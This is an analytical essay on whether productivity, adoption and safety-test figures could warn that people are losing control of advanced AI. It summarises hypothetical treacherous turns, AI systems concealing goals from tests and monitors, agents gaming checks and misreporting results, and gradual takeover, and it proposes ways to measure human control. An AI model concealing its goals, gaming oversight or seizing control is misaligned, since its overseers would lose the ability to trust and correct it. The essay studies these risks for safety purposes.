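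The AI Futures Project does not expect humans to keep effective control as AI becomes superintelligent if the race between developers continues. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040. In that scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two countries had not acted.

If these dates are roughly right, AI might go from replacing researchers to being able to take over within a year or two, which is less than the 30 months growth needed in the example above. But in August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace human researchers before 2029. The group moved its forecast by more than a year in under three months, and the largest reason was METR's report. Someone who put less weight on that report could accept Kokotajlo's argument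 about delays and still expect the economy to change first.

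## The view that useful and misaligned systems look the same

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree about whether the economy would change before the point of no return. Their dispute matters much less if a misaligned AI system would work just as well as a well-behaved one for as long as people could stop it. Productivity, revenue and safety records might then all improve early and visibly without showing whether people were keeping control.

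### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical period in which AI drives trucks and flies military drones. Investigators trace occasional accidents to the AI's poor judgement. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general system in a sandbox, a closed test environment. The system behaves well, and better as it becomes more intelligent, so the researchers let it out.

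Bostrom uses the term *treacherous turn* for the possibility that an AI cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own goals without warning once it is strong enough. A weak system with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to cooperate, because developers who saw it misbehave could shut it down or change its goals. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the Alignment Forum, adds that a weak system can gain by trading with people, while a strong one may gain more by taking what it wants. The system's goal is the same before and after the turn, so looking for a change in its goal would give no warning.

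Two of Bostrom's variants are harder still to guard against. In one, a system malfunctions in some reassuring way and lets its developers terminate it, because it expects them to build a successor with similar goals and to trust that successor more. In the other, the system's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money, without any deception, until it works out how to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

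### Why safety tests can mislead

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Holden Karnofsky, Cold Takes, 2022) gives four reasons why testing AI may not be like crash-testing a car, which shows engineers roughly what would happen in a real crash.

He names one of them after Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while many of his rivals failed drug tests, and was later found to have run a very sophisticated doping programme. Suppose developers change how they train an AI system and then find fewer cases of deception. The system may have become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at judging when they would catch it. The last would be useful if firms audited AI widely, because the system would behave well wherever it expected an audit.

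Audits don't help with what Karnofsky calls the King Lear problem. Lear gave his kingdom to the two daughters who flattered him, and they showed their contempt once they had it. Developers can observe how an AI system behaves while they can switch it off, but they cannot safely test how it would behave with a real opportunity to disempower them. Volkswagen programmed its engines to control emissions only during laboratory tests, and Karnofsky guesses that regulators found out by testing cars on the road and working out how the programming operated. The equivalent of a road test would give an AI system a real chance to take over, which nobody should do, and an AI system's workings are harder to understand than Volkswagen's programming.

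The remaining problems concern how capable AI systems are. In 2022, safety researchers could not study the kind of deception they feared, because the systems they had were too weak to carry it out. That has changed, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues alone found hundreds of credible scheming-related incidents. But the problem would return with systems far more capable than people, and Karnofsky compares preparing for them to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials.

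### Christiano's failure story

In Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), every AI system tries to make things look good by standards people have set, and none plots in secret. AI runs factories, shipping and investment funds, and the economy booms, much as he predicted in *Takeoff speeds*. The decisions soon become too complicated for people to evaluate, so they judge by results, such as Amazon paying its shareholders, account balances going up, and American cities surviving in war games.

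The early failures are easy to see. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter without the revenue to match. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the communications so that everything appears fine. People fix these problems by penalising any fraud they later discover and adding more auditors, cameras and satellites. The fixes work, and the systems learn to avoid anything that people would eventually recognise as a problem.

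By then, however, machines are building the sensors, and people can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons only by asking another AI. People also train watchdog systems to look for frightening developments, but the watchdogs always find some, and people stop listening. Eventually the systems for detecting problems fail, and the failure doesn't appear in any report. Machines disable sensors, seize data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

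Christiano does not present this as the most likely future. He assumes that alignment is harder and society more competent than he expects, and puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He thinks things could plausibly go wrong much earlier and more messily, with AI systems committing widespread fraud and theft. People would then have plenty of warning, though they might still fail to act on it.

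### Why good performance would carry no information

One can state the argument precisely. Suppose that while oversight works, a misaligned system *M* and an aligned system *A* choose the same actions with the same probabilities in every situation. Let *Y* be any measure that depends only on those actions and on outside conditions that are the same in both cases. *Y* could be a firm's productivity, its AI revenue or its count of incidents. Then, for every value *y*,

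*P(Y = y | M) = P(Y = y | A)*

and the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who thought a system had a 5% chance of being misaligned should still think so after ten years of excellent results.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved a version of this view for safety tests. The proof assumes that testers observe a finite set of situations, that a system can respond to cues correlated with testing, and that two possible systems act identically in the observed situations but differently elsewhere. The probability of any test record depends on what the testers do, what cues the system receives and how it responds. All three are the same for both systems, so no test confined to those situations can distinguish them, however much data the testers collect.

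Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional, and it depends almost entirely on the assumption that such a pair of systems exists. The theorem shows that good behaviour alone cannot certify that a system is aligned, but it does not show how likely developers are to build a system that conceals its goals.

Testing can still help if only some misaligned systems conceal themselves perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 systems are misaligned, and that half of those would reveal their misalignment under enough testing. Finding and removing those 25 would reduce the misaligned share from 5% to about 2.6% (25 of 975), but more tests of the same kind could not reduce it further.

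More realistic tests might. A system that cannot tell a test from real use has to behave the same way in both, and Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far its behaviour can differ:

*V ≤ √(2I)*

Here *V* is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any behaviour, and *I* is how much information the system's cues carry about which setting it is in. If the cues fully reveal the setting, *I* is about 0.69 and there is effectively no limit on *V*. If *I* is 0.005, the probabilities can differ by at most ten percentage points. Even a ten-point difference would be far too much for a behaviour that only has to happen once. A real opportunity to take over may be the clearest cue, because testers would find it very hard to fake.

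*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) describes an imaginary gardening AI that plants native flowers when its owner visits and replaces them with simple grasses when nobody is watching. An unannounced visit would expose it. A more patient AI would plant flowers every day until the owner signed over the land, so no visit before then would expose it.

Tests can also miss a danger when the system isn't hiding anything. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that was tested on very few snowy roads and then sold in a snowy region. If a dangerous condition comes up in one test case in 100,000, then 10,000 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. Testers would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. The dangerous car is therefore almost as likely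 as a safe one to pass all 10,000 tests.

### How a good record raises the stakes

Bostrom's story also supports the stronger claim that danger can rise while the indicators look good, because people give more authority to systems that perform well. By the time his researchers let the AI out of its sandbox, the pessimists have been wrong for years, large industries depend on AI, and nobody wants to stop just as the work is about to succeed.

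The danger depends on how likely a system is to be misaligned and how much harm it could do if it were. Suppose testing lowers the probability of misalignment from 5% to 2.6%, and a firm responds by putting the system in charge of ten times as much. If the potential harm grows in proportion, the expected harm is about five times what it was, even though the firm had good reason to become more confident.

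A misaligned system that was waiting for power would also pass the low-stakes trials that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, and it would gain power by passing them. Aligned systems earn trust in the same way, so growing trust is not evidence of misalignment. But as trust grows, more depends on whether it is justified. Firms can observe how much authority they have handed over to a system, even if they cannot observe its goals.

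### What a misaligned system would need

For the treacherous turn to happen without warning, a system needs long-term goals, an understanding of its own situation, nearly perfect concealment, and usually some way to cooperate with other copies or later versions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines these requirements in *Scheming AIs* (2023). His gut estimate is a roughly 25% chance that ordinary training methods would turn a goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better-than-human model into one that performs well largely to gain power later.

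The easiest requirement for a system to meet is probably understanding its own situation. A system that works on real tasks with internet access can find out that it is an AI in training, and knowing this helps it do the tasks.

Long-term goals are less certain. Training rewards a system for what it achieves over some limited period, and penalises any goal that leads it to sacrifice reward now for something later. But developers also want AI that can, for example, make money for a company over the next year, and a system with goals that extend over a year might have goals that extend further. Carlsmith also gives some weight to the argument that a very wide range of goals would motivate scheming, while few would produce equally good behaviour honestly. He admits that counting possibilities can mislead. If Bob prefers Mexican food, we can't predict much about where he will eat from the fact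 that there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and training may similarly favour some goals over others.

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, thinks Bostrom's case is exaggerated. In his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) says Bostrom's arguments show that terrible outcomes are possible, but people discuss these outcomes as if they were likely. He adds that the dangers come from systems that maximise a reward, rather than from AI in general. The first objection is right about the treacherous turn, so anyone who thinks misalignment is likely needs another reason, such as the counting argument.

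To avoid detection, a misaligned system would have to start hiding its goals very early. There may be a brief moment, which Bostrom calls the "conception of deception", when a system first realises that it should hide them. Bostrom thinks it might then quickly hide that realisation too. But before that moment it would have had the goals without knowing to hide them, and developers might have noticed. It would also have to avoid mistakes afterwards. If each task carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a slip that people noticed, the chance of completing a million tasks without one would be about 1 in 22,000.

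That calculation probably makes concealment look harder than it is. A misaligned system that does good work and waits has nothing to hide in most of its tasks. Sabotaging safety research while people were still in charge would be much riskier, and Carlsmith expects it to reduce performance more noticeably. A slip would also expose the system only if people recognized it as more than an ordinary bug.

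Waiting also has to be worthwhile for a misaligned system. Carlsmith imagines that GPT-6 is too weak to escape but GPT-8 will be strong enough. GPT-6 would then have to influence GPT-7's goals, and GPT-7 those of GPT-8, while people monitored them all. Training might also change GPT-6's own goals. Carlsmith compares it to a person who stacks bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting the person's brain to stack bricks better. That person might end up caring mainly about bricks. Successive versions could cooperate more easily if they had similar goals by default, which Carlsmith thinks is a real possibility. Copies of a single model would presumably have similar goals, but one careless copy could expose all the others.

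All of these requirements are plausible, but all except perhaps situational awareness are quite uncertain. If one doesn't hold, some misaligned systems will reveal themselves early, and experiments on concealment can test whether they do. But Christiano's failure story requires only that people train AI on results they can measure and then lose the ability to check anything else, so it could happen without long-term plots or cooperation between versions. Evidence that AI systems are poor schemers would therefore count strongly against the treacherous turn but much less against his story.

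The philosopher John Danaher thinks the argument may prove too much. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher 2015) compares Bostrom with religious thinkers who deny that apparently pointless suffering is evidence against God, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Bostrom similarly denies that apparently safe behaviour shows an AI to be safe, and adds that an AI might deliberately fail difficult tests to hide its abilities. Danaher argues that, if so, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson might already have been hiding its abilities. He thinks that either this idea is absurd or people should be shutting down AI research altogether.

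An intermediate position is that the ratio is 1 only for a system that can recognise oversight and plan around it. Engineers had good reasons to think Watson could do neither, based on how they had built it rather than on its good behaviour. For systems like that, a good safety record is evidence of safety. This argument becomes weaker as AI becomes more capable, because much of the evidence that a modern system is too weak to scheme comes from tests it could fail on purpose.

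### What could still give warning

Even if a misaligned system met all these requirements, people could still measure their own ability to check its work and reverse its decisions. These measures do not show whether a system is misaligned either. But loss of control depends on what people are able to do, so it could happen even with a system that had behaved perfectly. A decline in these abilities is a direct sign that control is eroding, whatever the system's goals are.

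Karnofsky borrows an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and must use interviews and work trials to choose an adult to run it. Candidates who want to steal the money will do as well as the honest ones. The child cannot learn much from the candidates' performance, but can learn something important by noticing how little of it an eight-year-old can judge.

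Christiano's story contains many signs of this kind. While profits and safety figures remain excellent, people stop understanding the factory designs, chief executives get their talking points from AI assistants, and academics study machines that AI has designed. For a while people can still shut everything down, although any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Later they lose the ability to shut it down at all. Christiano points out in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, that people who deploy AI in a field now often have to understand the field quite well, but that AI is likely to take over this work too. A firm could track its dependence on AI by asking how many of its staff can explain a system's decisions without the system's help, or how long they would need to do the system's work themselves.

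Looking inside a system might also help, because two systems can act alike for different reasons. Srivastava calculates that if a probe correctly identifies 75% of dangerous internal states and 75% of harmless ones, about 158,000 samples would be enough to estimate the risk in real use to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. But Bostrom thinks a sufficiently clever system would expect such surveillance and disguise its thinking. Internal evidence is useful only if the system cannot do that, whereas a count of staff who can do the work by hand does not depend on the system's honesty.

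People have to make these measurements without relying on the AI, which could otherwise distort the results. Shutdown drills run into the King Lear problem, because a successful drill shows only that people can switch off a system that lets them. It is more informative to check things the system does not control, such as whether a separate team holds the backups and can cut the power by hand. The checks also have to take place wherever the most capable systems are, because an AI company might lose control of an unreleased model within a few weeks while the rest of the economy could still manage without AI.

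## The view that control erodes through delegation and can be measured directly

People could also lose control without any AI system hiding its goals. They might hand over decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until no human was deciding anything important. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says there might be no dramatic moment. The loss of control could even feel like a relief, because decisions would seem to get easier.

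*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people might remain numerous and prosperous while being disempowered. It counts their disempowerment as permanent only if they have lost both their influence over society's direction and every realistic means of restoring it. Anyone who wants a warning would therefore need to measure how much people still decide and how easily they could take decisions back.

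### Why institutions serve people

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people influence economies, states and cultures partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy. These systems also need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate, so they can't neglect people for long. AI that replaced human labour and thought would remove much of that need and also weaken people's deliberate influence.

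A firm that replaced its staff with cheaper AI could undercut its competitors until they did the same. Workers would lose bargaining power, and as wages became a smaller part of income, their spending would have less effect on what firms made. The AI would not necessarily do the work as people would want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) considers teams of humans and AI that outcompete human-only teams because they are more efficient, even though their output departs from the human-only teams' values.

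A government that raised most of its money from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. Some oil-rich states already work a little like this, because their rulers can pay for police and civil servants without taxing the population much. AI could also replace the police and civil servants, who can currently refuse an order. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which elections continue but representatives merely ratify what algorithms recommend.

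Cultures have so far had to keep their members alive and productive or die out. That constraint would no longer apply if AI did the work, including writing most news, entertainment and political argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is sceptical of most of the theory but accepts this point.

Each change makes the others easier. Firms that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising. Voters who hear mostly favourable accounts of AI may support looser rules, which let firms automate more.

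Output and satisfaction could rise while control erodes. Suppose wages make up 60 of a national income of 100, and over ten years national income doubles while labour's share halves. Total wages are still 60, so nobody's pay has to fall. With a flat 30% tax on all income, public revenue doubles from 30 to 60, and the government can afford better hospitals. But wages now provide 30% of its revenue instead of 60%, so it depends half as much on its citizens' work. Someone who looked only at growth, pay and public services would conclude that the country was doing very well.

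### From advice to dependence

Imagine a supermarket chain that employs 40 buyers to decide what to order. The table gives invented figures for what happens as it hands this work to AI.

| Stage | Orders buyers change | Buyers employed | Time to restore manual ordering | Annual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises | 30% | 40 | 1 day | $11 million |
| Buyers approve routinely | 2% | 20 | 2 weeks | $13 million |
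| AI places most orders | 0.1% | 5 | 4 months | $15 million |
| Chain depends on AI | 0% | 0 | over a year | $16 million |

At first the buyers treat the system's suggestions as one opinion among several. The suggestions are good, so the buyers start approving them with little thought, and the chain gives each buyer twice as many to approve. Managers then let the system place small orders by itself, and later large ones, because waiting for approval costs money and a competitor has stopped waiting.

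Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, would track this change by measuring the fraction of the system's decisions that take effect without any real chance for someone outside it to reverse them. They expect competition to push that fraction up, since firms must pay human reviewers and wait for them. Their model is theoretical and includes no data from firms, but the incentive they describe is familiar.

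By the last stage, the experienced buyers have left and nobody has trained replacements. Suppliers have connected their own systems to the chain's. The managers can still switch the AI off, but doing so would empty the shelves within days. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* lists both causes: people lose skills after long reliance on AI, and organisations cut staff in the false belief that AI can replace them.

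Profit rises at every stage, and the managers are probably pleased with each decision. Some of the improvement could be false. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes an AI agent that has to rescue a failing physics simulation. The agent could make the simulation finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, which would hide evidence of a physical error. The supermarket's system might similarly reduce recorded waste by labelling spoiled food as donations.

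If one chain fails, its customers can shop elsewhere. The situation is much worse if every chain has reached the last stage, because nobody remembers how to stock a supermarket without AI. MIT describes an economic model in which AI agents weaken people's incentive to learn, which erodes the general knowledge that their learning sustains. In this model, modestly accurate AI can have a net benefit, but very accurate AI does more harm than good, and the stock of knowledge has a tipping point.

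### Measuring control in a firm

Researchers who take this view want to measure control directly, by asking whether people can understand what an AI system does, override it, reverse its decisions and do without it. Adoption figures are a poor substitute. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of everyone using AI to write all their code, which could mean that programmers have become helpless or just that they are getting far more done.

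Firms can easily record how often people override an AI system. Boudreaux recommends watching this figure, along with how much time people have to decide and how many tasks the AI has authority over. But a fall in overrides is ambiguous. If a supermarket's buyers go from changing 30% of the AI's orders to changing 2%, either the system has improved or the buyers have stopped checking the orders.

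A *seeded-flaw test*, in which managers plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch, can help tell these apart. If managers slipped 100 absurd orders into the queue, the low override rate would be fairly reassuring if the buyers caught 90, but their approval would be a formality if they caught only 10. The test covers only the kinds of error that managers think to plant. A commenter on the same post adds that the test also misses organisational failures, such as a firm responding slowly to a correctly identified problem or avoiding a response because it fears liability.

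*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but have little practical effect. It recommends examining past cases to see whether reviewers could change the outcome. This would catch a problem that the seeded-flaw test misses, though only after the decisions had taken effect.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) looks instead at who has the power to settle a decision. A *decisive coalition* is a group that can settle it whatever everyone else wants, and the coalition is minimal if losing any member would end that power. If any two of a bank's three human loan officers can approve a loan, there are three minimal coalitions, all of them human. If the bank adds an AI system as a fourth officer and still requires two votes, there are six, and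 three of them include the AI. If only the AI can approve loans, one minimal coalition remains, with no humans in it. In the end state Moon and Boudreaux describe, a single minimal coalition decides every question.

Counting coalitions is a clear measure of formal power, but the count wouldn't change if the AI only chose which applications the loan officers saw. Moon and Boudreaux call this *agenda control*. Boudreaux thinks it would be practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out. The bank could look for it by having someone read a random sample of the applications the AI didn't show the loan officers.

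They also advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The supermarket could run one region by hand for a week each year and time how long it took to fill the shelves. But this would not show what would happen if every chain had to do the same at once and competed for the few experienced buyers left. It would also understate the problem if switching to manual ordering took two weeks but bankrupted the chain.

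### Measuring control in an economy

The closest equivalents for a whole economy are labour's share of income and the share of public revenue that comes from wages. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, these figures roughly measure how much institutions still need that work.

Both figures would be imperfect measures of people's influence. Labour's share can fall because large firms gain market power, and it includes the salaries of chief executives. It can also fall while people keep plenty of influence, if they own the machines through their pension funds. Public revenue is similarly hard to interpret. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy. A government that taxed AI companies to protect its citizens would also depend less on taxing wages.

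Neither figure shows whether a country could run its hospitals or power stations without AI. To learn that, a government would have to collect the results of manual drills from individual organisations, and essential services would be a sensible place to start.

### A model of governability

It would help to know which levels of these measures are dangerous. David Johnston and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, have tried to work this out for the narrower question of whether AI systems that build the next generation of AI will keep cooperating with human oversight. Their model does not cover gradual disempowerment, though they think someone could adapt it to do so.

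The model divides the work of developing AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work makes later systems harder to oversee. It can arise by accident from cooperative work, which EleutherAI calls *leakage*, or it can reproduce itself in later systems. Developers find and fix some of it. In simplified form,

*new uncooperative work = (1 − f) × (k × cooperative work + uncooperative work)*

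Here *f* is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have fixed, *k* is the rate of leakage, and human work counts as cooperative. EleutherAI's central estimates are that *f* is 28%, *k* is 6.2%, and 5% of AI work is currently uncooperative. Humans still contribute about five times as much as AI, so about 5% of all new work is uncooperative and the share stays steady. If AI did all the work and nothing else changed, about 8% of new work would be uncooperative, and the share would start to climb. On the central path, the share eventually settles at about 25%.

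The share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after AI's contribution equals that of humans. EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats 10% as the threshold for high risk. In this model, people keep or lose control of AI gradually over the whole period, not at the moment of equality, so they have no single handoff to prepare for.

EleutherAI also simulated many possible futures to see whether visible misbehaviour would give warning. The uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of them. That figure was 60% among futures where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today when AI's contribution equalled that of humans, and 29% among those where it was higher.

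These figures imply that the worrying observation is only about 1.3 times as probable in the bad futures as in the good ones, while the reassuring one is about 2.8 times as probable in the good futures as in the bad. By the time AI contributes five times as much as humans, these likelihood ratios are about 1.9 and 7. The signal therefore carries some information, but it carries more later, when there is less time to act. A clean record could never prove that people were safe, because every good future has a bad counterpart with a rate of observed misbehaviour that stays within two percentage points of its own.

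The results depend heavily on guesses. In its model, EleutherAI assumes that all of today's misbehaviour can reproduce itself in later systems, though it accepts that this isn't true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour could do so, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5%. EleutherAI also assumes that developers detect half of all misbehaviour, because there is no direct estimate.

Developers could improve that estimate by keeping old models and testing them again with newer audits. Anthropic's published results suggest that newer audits tend to find more misbehaviour in the same model. Once newer audits stopped finding more, researchers could estimate how much the original audits had missed. This estimate would come late, but it would show whether oversight had been keeping up. EleutherAI presents the model as a proof of concept, which seems right.

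### Reliable tools

People depend on many tools, but few would say that pilots have lost control to their autopilots. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and better decisions could give them more effective control over their situation.

This is a good argument for delegating to AI that people know to be aligned, but they may not know whether a system is aligned if a misaligned one would perform just as well. Being able to take decisions back from the AI then works as insurance, which is most valuable when mistakes are hard to undo. DeBardeleben says an agent that only summarises logs needs little supervision, unlike one that can change a simulation and submit jobs. He accepts that legal liability gives firms a reason to be careful, but it applies mainly after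 the harm unless firms turn it into preventive controls.

Shu and Wei add that small risks accumulate. If each action has an independent one in a million chance of causing irreversible harm, a system that takes a million actions has about a 63% chance of causing such harm at least once. A tool can therefore be very reliable in each use and still need someone who can stop it.

### Owners and voters

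*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that humans could reverse course. They would still own most capital, and could tax whatever AI systems earned. Only dozens of people control the leading governments and AI companies, and if alignment were solved, truthful AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose power. The essay's guess is that all humans losing power even if alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It adds that a gradual problem would give people time to understand and respond to it.

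*Why do we need social singularity?* similarly objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. It argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise and resist, perhaps before AI had done much. It compares this to a bank run, in which customers' belief that a bank will fail can make it fail.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answers in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin that owners have lost power before. English aristocrats had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most did not share in the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and became figureheads. But the example of kings partly supports the other side, because Charles I was executed and James II was deposed along the way, so people at the time could hardly have missed what was happening.

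Boudreaux gives more direct reasons why a reversal might fail. AI systems in charge would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. These reasons apply only once delegation has gone a long way, so they support measuring delegation early.

The objection seems strong against the claim that all humans would lose power, but weaker against the claim that most would. If a few owners could still correct the systems or shut them down, humans would not have lost control of AI, however badly everyone else fared. Labour's share of income might fall as far whether or not those owners kept control, so it cannot distinguish a loss of control from a concentration of power. The time needed to restore manual operation is a better indicator, because owners need to be able to restore it as much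 as voters do.

### The missing unit

Human influence also has no agreed unit. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) requires a measure of power to assume nothing about which goals are likely, reflect steering rather than luck, have a meaningful zero and one, and show how much a person has lost. It finds that established measures do not meet these requirements. One, called POWER, averages how well someone could do across many possible goals. It needs an assumption about how likely each goal is and gives a high score to someone who receives rewards whatever they do.

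Another measure, *empowerment*, is the amount of information that a person's actions can carry into the future. A remote control with eight buttons, each with a different effect, would give a person three bits of empowerment. The score would be the same if the buttons were unlabelled or the person wanted none of the effects. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* uses a similar example, a remote control for the whole universe, to show that having many options is not the same as being in charge.

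Firms can still make useful measurements without a general unit. The supermarket's managers can see that restoring manual ordering would now take four months instead of two weeks. But nobody could add that figure to a bank's override rate and a country's labour share to calculate how close people were to the point of no return.

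## What productivity, adoption and market figures have shown

These views imply different expectations for the economic figures of late 2026. If Christiano is right, revenue from AI should already be rising steeply, and national output should follow before any system can escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect many firms to use AI, few to trust it with consequential work, and productivity to grow at about its usual rate. If Kokotajlo is right, research inside AI companies could speed up sharply while national statistics still looked ordinary. Someone who thinks useful and misaligned systems look the same would expect good figures whether or not people were keeping control. Someone worried about delegation would watch labour's share of income and would not find growth reassuring.

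These predictions overlap a good deal. Christiano came to expect total output to respond late, so ordinary growth alongside booming AI revenue would fit both his view and Kokotajlo's.

### Productivity and jobs

American productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). A month later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the estimate to 4.9%, the highest rate since the third quarter of 2020. Output outside farming grew by 4.9% while hours worked didn't change. Employers added only 63,000 jobs a month, according to *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026), although GDP grew at a rate of 4.3%. The economy then lost jobs in November, when HRD America put unemployment at 4.0%.

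If AI were starting to do people's work, one would expect more output from the same hours. Productivity grew by only 2.4% over the whole year, so it grew at a rate of about 1.6% in the three quarters before the surge. Growth has averaged 2.3% since the end of 2019, which is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. Much of the improvement on the 2010s also came before AI agents could do much.

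Productivity figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated the annual rate at 2.1% in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and a month of extra data raised the estimate by 0.3 percentage points. An ordinary revision like this could hide the whole effect of AI in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario.

Some revisions come much later. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for six successive quarters, beginning in the spring of 2024, which raised its estimates of productivity. It also put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%. It must have lowered that figure since, because in December it called 4.9% the highest rate in six years. A government shutdown had already delayed the third-quarter figures by two months, as *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* notes.

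It would take a long time to detect a small change in the trend even if nobody revised anything. Suppose, for illustration, that quarterly growth rates vary around their trend with a standard deviation of three percentage points, and that analysts accept a change once it exceeds two standard errors. If trend growth rises by *d* points, the number of quarters they need is

*n = (2 × 3 / d)²*

It would take 36 quarters, or nine years, to confirm a rise of one percentage point in productivity growth, but only two quarters to confirm a rise of five points. Productivity statistics could therefore confirm explosive growth fairly quickly, but they would probably miss the smaller, earlier changes that left more time to act. Rising productivity would also be weak evidence that humans were about to lose control, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because productivity should rise in almost any future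 where AI is useful.

Labour's share of output is closer to what people worried about delegation want to measure. It fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the same year, profit per unit of output rose by 18.7% at corporations outside finance. Kulveit and colleagues would expect changes in this direction if institutions were starting to need people's work less. However, labour's share had been falling since around 2000, long before firms could hand much work to AI. It also falls temporarily whenever productivity jumps and pay takes time to catch up. Hourly pay rose at a rate of 2.8% in the third quarter, so at least part of the fall in labour's share could disappear if pay catches up or the Bureau revises output down.

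### Young workers and adoption surveys

If AI were replacing workers, the effect might appear first among people starting their careers, since firms can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss staff. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for this effect in American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly.

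The Budget Lab at Yale, by contrast, found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole in 2025, almost three years after the release of ChatGPT. Both findings could be right, because young people in exposed occupations make up a small part of the workforce. But it is hard to be sure that AI caused the fall. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before AI was supposed to have started affecting jobs.

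Payroll records are timely and fairly detailed, so studies like this could detect a change well before it affected national unemployment. The connection with losing control of AI is indirect. Firms that stop training junior staff could eventually become like the supermarket chain that had no buyers left, but that would take years to matter. A fall in junior hiring during an ordinary recession would also look much the same at first.

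Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on how a survey weights firms and what it asks them. In 2025, about one American firm in ten told the Census Bureau that it used AI to produce goods or services. That year, 88% of respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. The Census Bureau's survey gives a small restaurant the same weight as a large bank, and its question leaves out many uses that McKinsey's would include. Neither figure is wrong, but someone who compared one survey with the other could easily mistake the difference for rapid adoption.

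Even a consistent survey would mostly measure how many firms had begun to use AI. It would count a firm that uses AI to draft emails the same as one that lets AI run its warehouse. The count can approach 100% long before firms depend on AI, and then it can barely rise as that dependence grows. High adoption would give plenty of lead time, but its likelihood ratio is near 1, meaning it is about as likely to appear whether or not humans later lose control.

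### Revenue

Revenue responds sooner than national output, and it has grown much faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing fast enough to multiply eightfold in a year.

The acceleration comes partly from adding together companies that grow at different rates. Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. If one company earns $9 billion and multiplies its revenue by 3.5 every year, while another earns $1 billion and multiplies its revenue by ten, their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although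 neither company's growth rate has changed.

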